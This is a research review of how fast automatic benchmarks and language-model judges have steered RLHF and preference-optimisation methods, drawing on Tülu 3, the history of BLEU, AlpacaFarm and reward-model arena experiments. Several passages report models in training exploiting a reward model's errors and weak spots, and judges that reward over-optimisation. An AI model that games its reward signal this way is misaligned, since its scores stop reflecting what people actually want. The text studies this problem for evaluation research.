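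In March 2024, Lambert said his next article would argue that much of RLHF was overfitting to the available benchmarks. He thought open groups were doing this instead of matching what OpenAI and Anthropic did. He gave no measurements, but his own team tested for the problem later that year.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) divided their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. Afterwards, they ran earlier versions of the models on the unseen set to find out which decisions had generalized to it.

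| Comparison | Development benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model, before and after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning | Average of five skills: 78.1 → 80.7 | Average of five skills: 41.0 → 44.4 |
| Same model, mathematics only | MATH: 53.7 → 63.0 | DeepMind Mathematics: 49.7 → 49.8 |
| 8B model, without and with "persona" data in fine-tuning | IFEval: 53.6 → 72.8 | IFEval-OOD: 18.0 → 17.6 |
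| Tülu 3 70B against Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B assistant | AlpacaEval: 49.8 against 33.4 | HREF: 42.3 against 45.6 |

On average the decisions did carry over, which is evidence against the strongest version of Lambert's suspicion. The persona data was a clear exception. It consisted of synthetic training examples, some of which taught the model to follow precise instructions. Adding it raised the IFEval score by 19 points but made almost no difference on IFEval-OOD, a test the researchers built the same way with 52 new constraints. A team that saw only IFEval would have concluded that the data made its model much better at following instructions.

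The mathematics result has a simpler explanation. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models tended to use LaTeX even on DeepMind Mathematics, where the questions didn't ask for it. The researchers believe this interfered with the models' reasoning, and it also made the grading program miss some answers. The gain on MATH may therefore have included real mathematical skill that the unseen test didn't detect.

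The comparison with Meta's assistant is more relevant to alignment methods, because AlpacaEval and HREF both compare answers to open-ended requests. Tülu 3 scored well above Meta's assistant on AlpacaEval, which its developers had used, and slightly below it on HREF, which they had not. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks contain different mixtures of requests. HREF also used one Llama model as the judge and another to produce the baseline answers, which may have favoured Meta's assistant.

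The developers of an earlier AI2 model also held out a set of tasks when making development decisions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that improvements on the development benchmarks largely carried over to the held-out tasks, and recommends that all developers declare which tasks they held out. Lambert said in a 2026 lecture that the large laboratories do not disclose which public benchmarks they hold out. AI2's held-out tests were also automatic, so they could reveal overfitting to a particular benchmark but not a bias shared by all automatic tests.

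### Who still asks people

Large laboratories can afford far more human evaluation than AI2 can. According to Lambert's lecture, they still hill-climb on about 50 prioritised evaluations, report some of the public ones when they release a model, and reserve human A/B tests and arena-style ratings for qualities that benchmarks cannot measure. If this is accurate, price cannot be the only reason for using automatic scores in routine decisions, because companies with plenty of money use them too. However, Lambert works outside these companies, and the advantage he names for automatic scores is low noise. It is reasonable to guess that their speed also matters.

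Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* says that frontier laboratories leave academic benchmarks to their marketing departments and use human evaluation as their "gold standard". It doesn't name the laboratories or give figures on how often they use human evaluation. Surge AI sells human evaluation and data labelling to AI developers, so it profits if they believe this claim. *Benchmarks are broken* also carelessly says that 30% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, are wrong, whereas Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* says that 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

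Surge does have clients who buy human evaluations, and both descriptions could be true. A laboratory might use automatic scores to compare its training runs every day and ask people to judge the few candidates it is considering for release. People would then decide among those candidates, but the automatic scores would already have determined which methods got that far.

Some researchers distrust public votes for reasons unrelated to speed. Hugging Face calls crowdsourced evaluation brittle because it rewards flattery and flowery language over usefulness, and treats it as weak evidence. Wei accepts that many votes can average out noise, but he worries that nobody knows how much voters weigh style against correctness. He has also noticed that engineers from product backgrounds tend to consider the arena the gold standard, while people with doctorates care more about mathematics, code and physics.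 These researchers would probably give public votes limited weight even if the results arrived in minutes.

Open groups use one fast form of human judgement, which they call "vibe testing", where a researcher chats with the model and looks for anything odd. After fine-tuning, and again after preference optimisation, the Olmo 3 developers used their benchmarks to find the best candidates, then vibe-tested each one with a set of questions before making the final choice.

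Hugging Face's SmolLM team changed its training data because of vibe tests. SmolLM3 had acceptable benchmark scores but ignored every instruction to play a character, such as a pirate. The team found that a bug had removed every system message, the part of a prompt that sets the assistant's role, from the training data. In an earlier SmolLM project, a model trained on a science-heavy dataset answered "How are you?" with equations, so the team created a new dataset of everyday conversations. When Lambert used some of AI2's PPO-trained models, he found them "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", although they scored well on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

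These cases show that people can spot an obvious fault quickly, but they need more than a few conversations to detect a small improvement.

The gap between open groups and large laboratories extends to training data. In the 2024 interview, Lambert said that the closed laboratories buy preference data from human labellers, while AI2 could not afford to and used language-model judges. He cited a remark by John Schulman, a co-author of the study on reward-model overoptimisation, that human preference data is noisier but less biased than data from language models. An open group may therefore label its training data with one model judge and evaluate the result with a similar one, in which case any bias the two judges share will look like an improvement.

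### The work that Tülu 3 left out

The clearest testimony that evaluations affected what a team built comes from Lambert, who told The Cognitive Revolution that the Tülu 3 team had dropped some capabilities because it lacked evaluations it liked. Earlier in the interview, he had named long documents and multi-turn conversations among the abandoned parts of the project. He was certain the team could have improved the capabilities it dropped, but said that with 10 to 15 people working on separate parts of the model, progress was much easier when they could use a score to tell whether a change had helped.

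He gave the assistant's character as another example. AI2 had no evaluation for it, and he expected Tülu 3 to have a less consistent character than Anthropic's Claude. He did not know how to motivate people to spend four months on work that would not show up in any score, or how to justify it to the institute's chief executive. He thought people at Anthropic had the authority to decide what Claude should be like. This suggests that a team can develop a quality without a benchmark if someone has the authority to judge it.

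In these cases the team had no trusted evaluation, fast or slow, so the cases show the effect of having no score. Lambert's account does not establish whether a slow but reliable test of character would have been enough to justify the work, or whether the team would have ignored it because the results came too late to guide daily experiments.

His explanation for choosing DPO over PPO has little to do with evaluation. Earlier AI2 experiments had found PPO about 1% better, but it required roughly four times as much computing and experimental time, and the team could not get it to beat DPO in the new project. Better data and processes, by contrast, had improved results by about 14% between Tülu 2 and Tülu 3. In *RLHF roundup*, Lambert made a similar point about the variants of DPO. A popular training library already offered seven versions of the loss, but switching between them usually changed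 results less than switching between the common datasets did. If fast scores influenced the work at AI2, they probably affected the choice of training data more than the choice of algorithm.

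## How benchmarks were adopted and which methods spread with them

The accounts from AI2's members cover only one team. To see what happened across a whole field, one can compare when benchmarks and training methods appeared, and count what researchers reported in their papers. Machine translation has the longest record because its researchers have relied on the same automatic score, BLEU, for more than twenty years.

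### How BLEU works and where it fails

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 as a quick, cheap substitute for human ratings of translations. A program compares a system's translation with reference translations by professionals. It works out what share of the system's single words also occur in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the usual form of the score is

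BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

B, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the translation is longer than the reference and shrinks as the translation gets shorter, so a system cannot score well by translating only the easy words.

In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that the field relied too heavily on BLEU scores. One of their examples is a clumsy machine translation of a sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami. Counting punctuation marks as words, 15 of its 18 words match the reference translations, as do 10 of its 17 two-word sequences, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. Without a brevity penalty, that gives a score of about 0.42. BLEU ignores where the matching pieces appear in the sentence, so they can be rearranged in at least 40,320 ways, including one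 that begins "which will he was", without lowering the score.

The same researchers found two cases in which BLEU and human judges clearly disagreed. In a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the judges' favourite of seven entries ranked sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result. The other six came from phrase-based statistical systems, which assemble a translation from short phrases learned from translated texts. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved, but this rose to 87% when the human-assisted entry was excluded.

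The second case involved Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a statistical system on only 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that Systran's BLEU score greatly understated its quality.

Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems built on very different principles. This weakness could easily steer a field toward refining statistical systems, because researchers doing that would get useful feedback, while those trying another approach could produce good translations and still get poor scores.

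BLEU also became part of the training procedure. In 2003, Franz Josef Och introduced minimum error rate training, which adjusts a system's settings to get the best score on a set of example sentences. The search has to score more candidate translations than human raters could. Most of the six statistical systems in the 2005 evaluation used this method with BLEU. In this case the score clearly came first, and researchers then built a training method that raised it.

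Several groups had tried to give translation systems information about grammar, or about which sense of an ambiguous word the writer intended, and had failed to improve BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that the field might have abandoned this work too early and that it might deserve another look with human evaluation, but they did not carry out that evaluation.

### Why researchers kept using BLEU

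The critique had little effect on what researchers reported. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% reported no other metric and no human evaluation. Among papers from 2019 and 2020, 82.1% relied on BLEU alone.

Speed explains why researchers used an automatic metric, but not why they chose BLEU. Over the same decade, other researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, claiming they were better. Of these, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences Marie and colleagues studied, apart from the papers that introduced them. One of the few that did, chrF, compares sequences of letters and is also quick to compute. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of the field's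 yearly tests of metrics and found no year in which BLEU tracked human judgement better than chrF.

Marie and colleagues suspected that researchers stayed with BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones and thought they knew what a one-point difference meant. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores from other papers instead of rerunning the competing systems. Reviewers also added pressure. In 2017, one said they were "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a different metric and no BLEU. Once most earlier results are in one metric, researchers who switch can't compare their results with them, even if the new metric is just as fast.

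Change has been slow since then. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from thousands of conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers and was still the most common metric in 2025. COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, had been the second most common since 2022. Only 26% of translation papers included a human evaluation.

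### Whether BLEU led developers to reject better systems

Kocmi and colleagues had unusually good data on this question because they worked on Microsoft's translation systems. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, Microsoft's paid bilingual raters made 2.3 million judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems. But the developers used BLEU to guide their daily work, and sent a new system to the raters only if its BLEU score had improved. Speed likely mattered here, since Microsoft could afford millions of human judgements, although rating every rejected system would also have cost more.

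To look for signs that BLEU had affected development, the team compared two groups of system pairs. Each pair in the first group contained the previous year's best Microsoft system and the latest improved one, so BLEU had already filtered the candidates. Each pair in the second contained a Microsoft system and another company's, without that filtering. The table shows how often each metric ranked the system that raters preferred higher, counting only pairs whose human ratings showed a statistically significant difference.

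| Metric | Two Microsoft systems (161 pairs) | Microsoft against another company (246 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| chrF | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| COMET | 98.1% | 98.4% |

BLEU was among the weaker metrics in the unfiltered group but came first in the filtered one. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that BLEU had influenced development and that the team had rejected systems people would have preferred. They called this indirect evidence and suggested another explanation, that any metric may easily tell apart systems that pass a BLEU filter.

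The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. BLEU's lead over COMET is only two pairs out of 161. BLEU was also bound to do well in this group, because the candidates were chosen for their higher BLEU scores. Its 99.4% means that when raters saw a clear difference, they nearly always agreed that the new system was better. It isn't direct evidence about the systems that the raters never saw.

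The unfiltered group is a better guide to what the team may have lost. In that group, BLEU scored the wrong system higher in 23 of 246 pairs, and COMET did so in 4. If BLEU had a similar error rate on Microsoft's own candidates, the team probably discarded some improvements. Finding out how many would require people to rate the rejected systems.

Even large differences in BLEU can mislead. According to Kocmi and colleagues, *Tangled up in BLEU* found that in a quarter of cases where two systems were three to five BLEU points apart, raters saw no significant difference or preferred the lower-scoring system.

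Translation researchers still moved away from the systems that BLEU first favoured. The automatic entries in the 2005 evaluation were phrase-based statistical systems, while all the systems that Kocmi and colleagues studied were neural networks, and almost every translation paper reported BLEU during the change. A large enough improvement presumably shows up even in a biased score, so any lasting harm more likely came from smaller decisions like those at Microsoft.

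### From human raters to model judges

Researchers who trained assistants on human preferences at first also had people judge the results. In 2020, an OpenAI team led by Nisan Stiennon used human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts, then had labellers compare the summaries. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors compared InstructGPT's answers, and crowd workers compared answers from the assistant that Anthropic described that year. Most of today's fast benchmarks for open-ended answers came out in the 15 months or so from March 2023.

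| Date | Evaluation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Labellers compare summaries | OpenAI's summarisation models |
| 2022 | Contractors and crowd workers compare answers | InstructGPT; Anthropic's assistant |
| March–April 2023 | Vicuna's developers use GPT-4 as a judge | StableVicuna, trained with PPO |
| May–June 2023 | Chatbot Arena, AlpacaFarm, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | DPO |
| Late 2023 | The same benchmarks | Zephyr β and Tülu 2, trained with DPO; Starling, trained with reinforcement learning |
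| 2024 | Length-controlled AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard | SimPO, KTO and other alternatives to DPO |

AlpacaFarm has the most direct connection to method development. It uses language models to simulate human labellers, so researchers can try out preference-training methods without waiting for people. Its developers also checked its ranking of methods against a human ranking.

DPO came out while MT-Bench and AlpacaEval were appearing. The DPO paper already used GPT-4 to judge most of its results, with a smaller human study to check GPT-4's judgments. Developing the method didn't require either benchmark, so they could only have affected how widely it spread.

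In *Life after DPO*, a Stanford lecture, Lambert (2024) notes that the first well-known models trained with DPO came out more than four months after the method's release. DPO's simplicity and the available benchmarks don't fully explain when it took off, because both were already in place during those months. Zephyr β, the model that drew attention to DPO, combined it with a stronger base model, a new dataset called UltraFeedback and a learning rate that was unusually low at the time but later became standard.

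The benchmark scores from that winter don't explain DPO's success either. On MT-Bench, two DPO models, Zephyr β and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, scored 7.34 and 7.89 out of 10. Starling, which had only 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, scored 8.09, higher than any other model at the time except GPT-4. Researchers choosing a method by score alone would have copied Starling's. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because Starling also had its own preference dataset.

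AI2's own comparison avoids that problem. In preliminary results that Lambert presented, switching from DPO to PPO on the same UltraFeedback data raised several scores, with the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, a fast benchmark. Yet AI2 and many other groups continued to use DPO. Lambert expected many DPO models because the method was simple and worked well with existing software for training on many processors. The evidence therefore fits the 'easy and cheap' explanation for DPO's spread better than the explanation that fast benchmarks selected it.

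Fast benchmarks may have had more influence on the choice of data. Lambert's slides also compare DPO on two preference datasets. Anthropic's human comparisons, which researchers regard as noisy, brought small gains in chat, safety and truthfulness. UltraFeedback, which was labelled by a language model, brought larger gains. A group that looked at these scores would choose UltraFeedback. It was also free and ready to use, and academic groups had little human data of their own, so they had reasons besides the scores to choose it.

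### How many papers still ask people

Two studies have counted the evaluation methods used in text-generation research. They do not report preference-optimisation papers separately, but they show how common human evaluation remains in the wider field. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from major language-technology conferences and used three language models to identify those about long-form generation, excluding translation and code. Adding up its figures for each conference gives these totals.

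| Year | Papers on long-form generation | With human evaluation | Without human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 (61%) | 285 |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 (66%) | 298 |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 (43%) | 1,146 |

The share of papers using human evaluation fell, although their number almost doubled. The number of papers without it quadrupled, with nearly all of the increase in 2025. This fits Donoho's argument that a shared automatic score lets more groups take part, because many of the additional papers could have come from groups that could not organise human ratings. However, Mei and colleagues counted papers, not groups, and the kinds of papers may also have changed. Long-form generation grew from about a third of all conference papers to half in the same period.

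The timing also suggests that LLM judges did not immediately replace human evaluators. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval appeared in 2023, but the share of papers with human evaluation rose slightly in 2024 before it fell. Researchers and reviewers may have needed time to accept LLM judgments as sufficient evidence.

Yang and colleagues tracked the use of language-model judges in 3,334 papers on text generation, including translation. Fewer than 1% of papers used a judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years they covered, so judges mostly supplemented human evaluation rather than replacing it. In question answering, however, human evaluation fell steeply as judges spread, while translation researchers hardly used judges until 2025.

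Some of the remaining human evaluation now serves to check the judge, but only 16% of the papers from 2025 explicitly compared a judge with human ratings. The human evaluations are also often poorly documented. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers they examined included the instructions given to raters, and very few calculated how many ratings they needed.

### Benchmarks in preference-optimisation papers

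The available evidence on preference optimisation comes from individual papers. The examples below show which benchmarks researchers use and what reasons they give, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common those choices and reasons are.

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used language models to invent new training losses. Waiting several days for human votes on each candidate would have been impractical. The paper attributes AlpacaEval 2's popularity to its high correlation with Chatbot Arena. Later that year, *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* called AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard two of the most popular benchmarks for following open-ended instructions. Its researchers had limited access to GPT-4, so they used the open model Mixtral as the judge. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable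 with those from the standard judge, although the prompts are the same.

The same benchmarks remained in use in 2025 and 2026. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a new way of mixing existing preference data with fresh answers from the model in training, and reported results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval 2 to study when such fresh answers help. Two rounds of DPO on fresh answers raised one Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 24.6% to 44.5%, while two rounds on existing data raised it to 27.8%. For the small model Phi-2, existing data worked better.

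In that experiment, Sun and colleagues used a preference model to label the training pairs, in place of "expensive human preference", and a language-model judge to score the results. They chose the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark because earlier papers had used it, including the one that introduced SimPO, a popular simplification of DPO. Translation researchers kept using BLEU for much the same reason.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, went a step further and wrote the selection process down as an equation. In their framework, a developer chooses the training settings λ that give the best evaluation result:

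λ* = the λ that maximises E(θ(λ)),

where θ(λ) is the model trained with those settings and E is the evaluation score. This is a formal description of hill-climbing. Their own method replaces DPO's single constant β with a separate value for each pair of answers. Language models set this value according to how important and how certain the difference between the answers is. In experiments centred on AlpacaEval 2, it improved the length-controlled win rate of two models out of four, compared with ordinary DPO with a tuned β.

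Some researchers still check the language model judge against people. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) calls evaluation by language models "standard practice in alignment research", but also reports a small check with five volunteers. Three of them compared answers to 60 engineering questions, and three compared answers to 60 cooking questions. The judge agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 80% of the time. The volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. With so few comparisons, the check could detect only large errors in the judge's ratings.

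The reasons given in these papers are correlation with the arena, popularity, precedent and the price of human labels. Speed comes up more often in general discussions. Winata and colleagues, for example, wrote in their survey that automatic evaluation could reduce evaluation time and "accelerate research progress". The stated reasons do not show that speed was decisive, though it may matter to researchers who never mention it.

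### Whether training methods shaped the benchmarks

In the 2026 lecture on evaluation, Lambert proposes the opposite direction of influence, that "popular benchmarks are a reflection of the training best practices of their moment". He divides the history into four eras:

- **Chat, 2022–23:** Developers wanted basic knowledge and a good conversational style, and adopted MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.
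- **Many skills, 2023–24:** They also trained for mathematics, code, factual accuracy and safety, and added tests of each.
- **Reasoning and tools, 2024–26:** They trained models to write long chains of reasoning, and needed much harder problems to measure progress.
- **Agents and real work, now:** They test whether models can complete whole professional tasks inside software products.

Lambert says the new evaluations of the chat era "imitated RLHF training", and the dates support him. OpenAI and Anthropic were training assistants on human comparisons by 2022, before anyone had built a benchmark around a language-model judge. Both the training and the evaluations depend on choosing the better of two answers. The move to agents also supports him. Developers accepted slower tests when the quick benchmarks no longer measured what they were training for, which suggests that speed was not their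 main concern.

In other cases the benchmark came first. BLEU preceded minimum error rate training by a year, and researchers had the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH for several years before training directly on automatically checked answers became common. Most of the alternatives to DPO also came after MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so their inventors could have used these benchmarks to decide which ideas to keep. The two benchmarks appeared too late to have shaped DPO itself.

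Dates alone can't prove this happened. Comparing equally simple DPO variants would be a stronger test, but it would require a count of the models developers trained with each variant, which the surveys by Mei, Yang and their colleagues do not include.

Benchmarks and training methods can also influence each other at the same time. Lambert describes a growing collection of more than 2,500 software environments, each with tasks and automatic checks, that developers can use to both train and test models. The same code then provides both the benchmark and the training method, much as BLEU once served both purposes in machine translation.

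Lambert's account fits the largest developers better than it fits research on preference optimisation. He places AlpacaEval and MT-Bench in the chat era, which in his chronology ended in 2023, but papers on new preference-optimisation methods, including variants of DPO, still used them in 2025 and 2026. By then, these benchmarks no longer reflected the most advanced training practice. Researchers kept them so that they could compare new methods with earlier ones, as translation researchers did with BLEU.

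## Experiments that ranked the same methods by fast score and by human vote

Adoption histories show which benchmarks researchers relied on, but not whether those benchmarks led them to the wrong methods. Testing that requires training several versions of a model, scoring them with a fast benchmark, and then asking people to judge the same versions. Two teams did something close to this in 2023 and 2024. A third team developed a method using only automatic scores, then entered one of its models in the arena.

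### The same methods in two pipelines

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a set of training methods through a simulated pipeline and a human one. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions, then had this starting model write pairs of answers to another 10,000. In the simulated pipeline, 13 annotators chose the better answer in each pair. Each combined a commercial language model with its own prompt, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. In the human pipeline, crowd workers chose the better answers.

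The researchers trained models on both sets of choices and measured how often the results beat Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. Artificial annotators judged the models trained on simulated choices, and crowd workers judged those trained on human choices. Human evaluation cost $242 per model, while artificial evaluation cost about $10. Most training runs took less than two hours on one machine with eight processors, so evaluation could easily have become the slow step.

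| Model | Win rate, simulated pipeline | Win rate, human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

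Expert iteration fine-tunes the starting model on its own best-of-n answers, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer from each pair. The researchers did not train GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 or LLaMA 7B, so for those models only the evaluation differs between the columns.

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98 across all ten models and 0.94 across the six that the researchers trained. Among those six, the rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring models. Crowd workers gave the starting model a higher win rate than the model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples (44.3% to 40.7%), while the artificial annotators gave it a lower one (36.7% to 39.2%). The other reversal was between PPO and ChatGPT. Crowd workers ranked PPO higher (55.1% to 52.9%), while the artificial annotators ranked ChatGPT higher (61.4% to 46.8%).

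Dubois and colleagues don't consider either reversal a major mistake. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain both leads in the human vote. They had also told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, which put it at a disadvantage because both kinds of annotator preferred longer answers.

One of the matches is also partly luck. The artificial annotators put the starting model only 0.1 points ahead of binary FeedME, while people put it 6.4 points ahead. If the artificial annotators had reversed that order, the correlation across the six models would have been 0.83.

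The simulator also affected which methods people judged. Two other training methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did poorly in development, so the researchers left them out of the crowd workers' evaluation. DPO tied with PPO in the simulator, but the published results don't include a human win rate for it. If the simulated annotators underrated Quark, the human evaluation could not have revealed the error, just as Microsoft's raters never saw the translation systems that BLEU had rejected.

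Choosing the right method did not guarantee a good model either. The PPO model that won 55% of human comparisons was trained on human choices. The best PPO model trained on the simulator's noisy choices won only 43% when crowd workers judged it, no better than the starting model's 44%. With the simulated annotators, PPO had shown a gain of ten points. A group that used the simulator to pick a method and then collected human data would have done well, but a group that stopped at the simulated result would have wrongly expected people to prefer the new model.

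### A judge that agreed with people and still misled

In one respect, the best single GPT-4 prompt imitated people better than the pool of 13 did. It agreed with the majority of three human raters 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the pool and 66% for another human. Dubois and colleagues then used a single GPT-4 prompt for both training and evaluation, and compared the results as they optimised harder.

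With human choices, win rates rose and then fell, as in the over-optimisation experiment by Gao and colleagues. The same happened with the noisy pool. With the single prompt, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 scored far higher than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A developer who relied on the single-prompt judge would have chosen the wrong method and optimised too far.

The researchers suspect that consistency explains the difference. A new human judgement disagreed with the majority about 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for a new GPT-4 judgement. Inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, with more errors for training to exploit. Crowd workers gave a PPO model trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels a win rate of 50%, compared with 43% for the model trained on the noisy pool's labels, even though the noisy pool best predicted how methods would behave with human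 data.

These results come from short, single-turn requests, one 7-billion-parameter base model and a small group of crowd workers. They are still good evidence that a judge can agree with people on individual comparisons about as often as people agree with each other, yet rank the worse training method higher.

### Nine reward models and six days of votes

The only real test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and have people judge the result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that this "long development-feedback cycle" limits how good reward models can become. They wanted a quick test to replace it, but first had to run the slow one to find out which quick test to trust.

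The researchers took nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the researchers paired the answer a reward model scored highest with one it ranked lower, and used these as the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. They chose the lower rank at random but used the same one for all nine reward models. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, so the resulting models differed only in which reward model had labelled their training data.

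Visitors to the arena compared the nine models and three unmodified Llama models from 10 to 16 September 2024, casting 12,190 votes, or about 2,000 per model. The table shows the resulting ratings alongside two quick measures of each reward model on past arena votes about hard prompts. Accuracy is how often the reward model picked the answer the voter preferred. Rank correlation is how well its scores reproduced the voters' ranking of 20 well-known models.

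| Reward model that labelled the data | Arena rating (95% interval) | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (the assistant as released) | 1178 (1168–1187) | | |
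| Skywork-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 0.86 |

Five of the trained models scored above the untrained one and four slightly below it. Only the top four have intervals entirely above the untrained model's. A full round of preference training with the bottom four reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. The biggest gain was 38 points on the arena's scale, which means winning about 55% of votes against the untrained model.

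### Which quick measure predicted the votes

A reward model's accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of the arena ratings. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for accuracy across all kinds of prompts. Accuracy on the reward model's weakest categories of prompts predicted slightly better, at up to 0.80, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weak spot. Accuracy on questions with known answers also predicted the ratings, and mathematics was the most predictive subject.

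A reward model's rank correlation with human voters barely predicted how well the assistant trained on its labels would do. Skywork-27B reproduced the voters' ranking of the 20 models better than any of the other eight, but it had the lowest accuracy, and the assistant trained on its labels ended up slightly below the untrained one. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an article by the same researchers on the arena's website, suggests that rank correlation and accuracy suit different jobs. In training, a reward model has to choose between individual answers, often very similar ones from the same model. Ranking 20 models averages over thousands of answers, so many individual mistakes cancel out.

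Developers usually defend judge benchmarks such as AlpacaEval by citing their rank correlation with the arena. The experiment does not show that this defense fails for ranking finished models, which is the use the researchers recommend. But a high correlation doesn't ensure that the same judge would label training data well.

The result for accuracy is fragile. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. It was also among the highest of more than 70 correlations the researchers calculated. Four of the researchers had helped create Athene, whose two reward models came top in both accuracy and votes. The table's figures for hard prompts give a correlation between accuracy and rating of 0.71 for all nine reward models, but only 0.28 without the two Athene models.

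The team also has ties to the arena, and its accuracy measure and final ratings both depend on arena voters. If those voters favor a certain style, a reward model that favors the same style will score well on both. When the researchers corrected the ratings for style, the correlations with the human-vote measures fell slightly, while the correlations with the known-answer measures did not change. The experiment used only one base model and only DPO, so reward models might rank differently under PPO.

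### RewardBench and its successors

RewardBench, the quick test Lambert helped create, fared worst. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower arena ratings. Frick and colleagues had deliberately picked high scorers, so the scores varied little, and a weak or even negative correlation could be partly due to chance.

Another possibility is that developers had fitted their reward models to the benchmark. Lambert reported in Interconnects that most of the top models scored between 60% and 70% when RewardBench came out, and that the best had since passed 90%. He also acknowledged that nobody had settled whether RewardBench scores predicted results after RLHF.

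Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a hint of such fitting. They built a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, mostly unreleased questions from real users, on which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. Scores on the old and new versions agreed closely for reward models the team had trained, but less closely for those from other developers, as one would expect if those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

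To test what the new scores predict, the team then used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from an early Tülu 3 model. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship for best-of-n on code and mathematics.

When Malik and colleagues instead used 17 reward models for PPO training, low RewardBench 2 scores identified the weak ones, but the decent ones, which scored from 49.8 to 68.5, all led to about the same result. A developer who raised a reward model's score from 50 to 68 would have gained almost nothing in the trained model.

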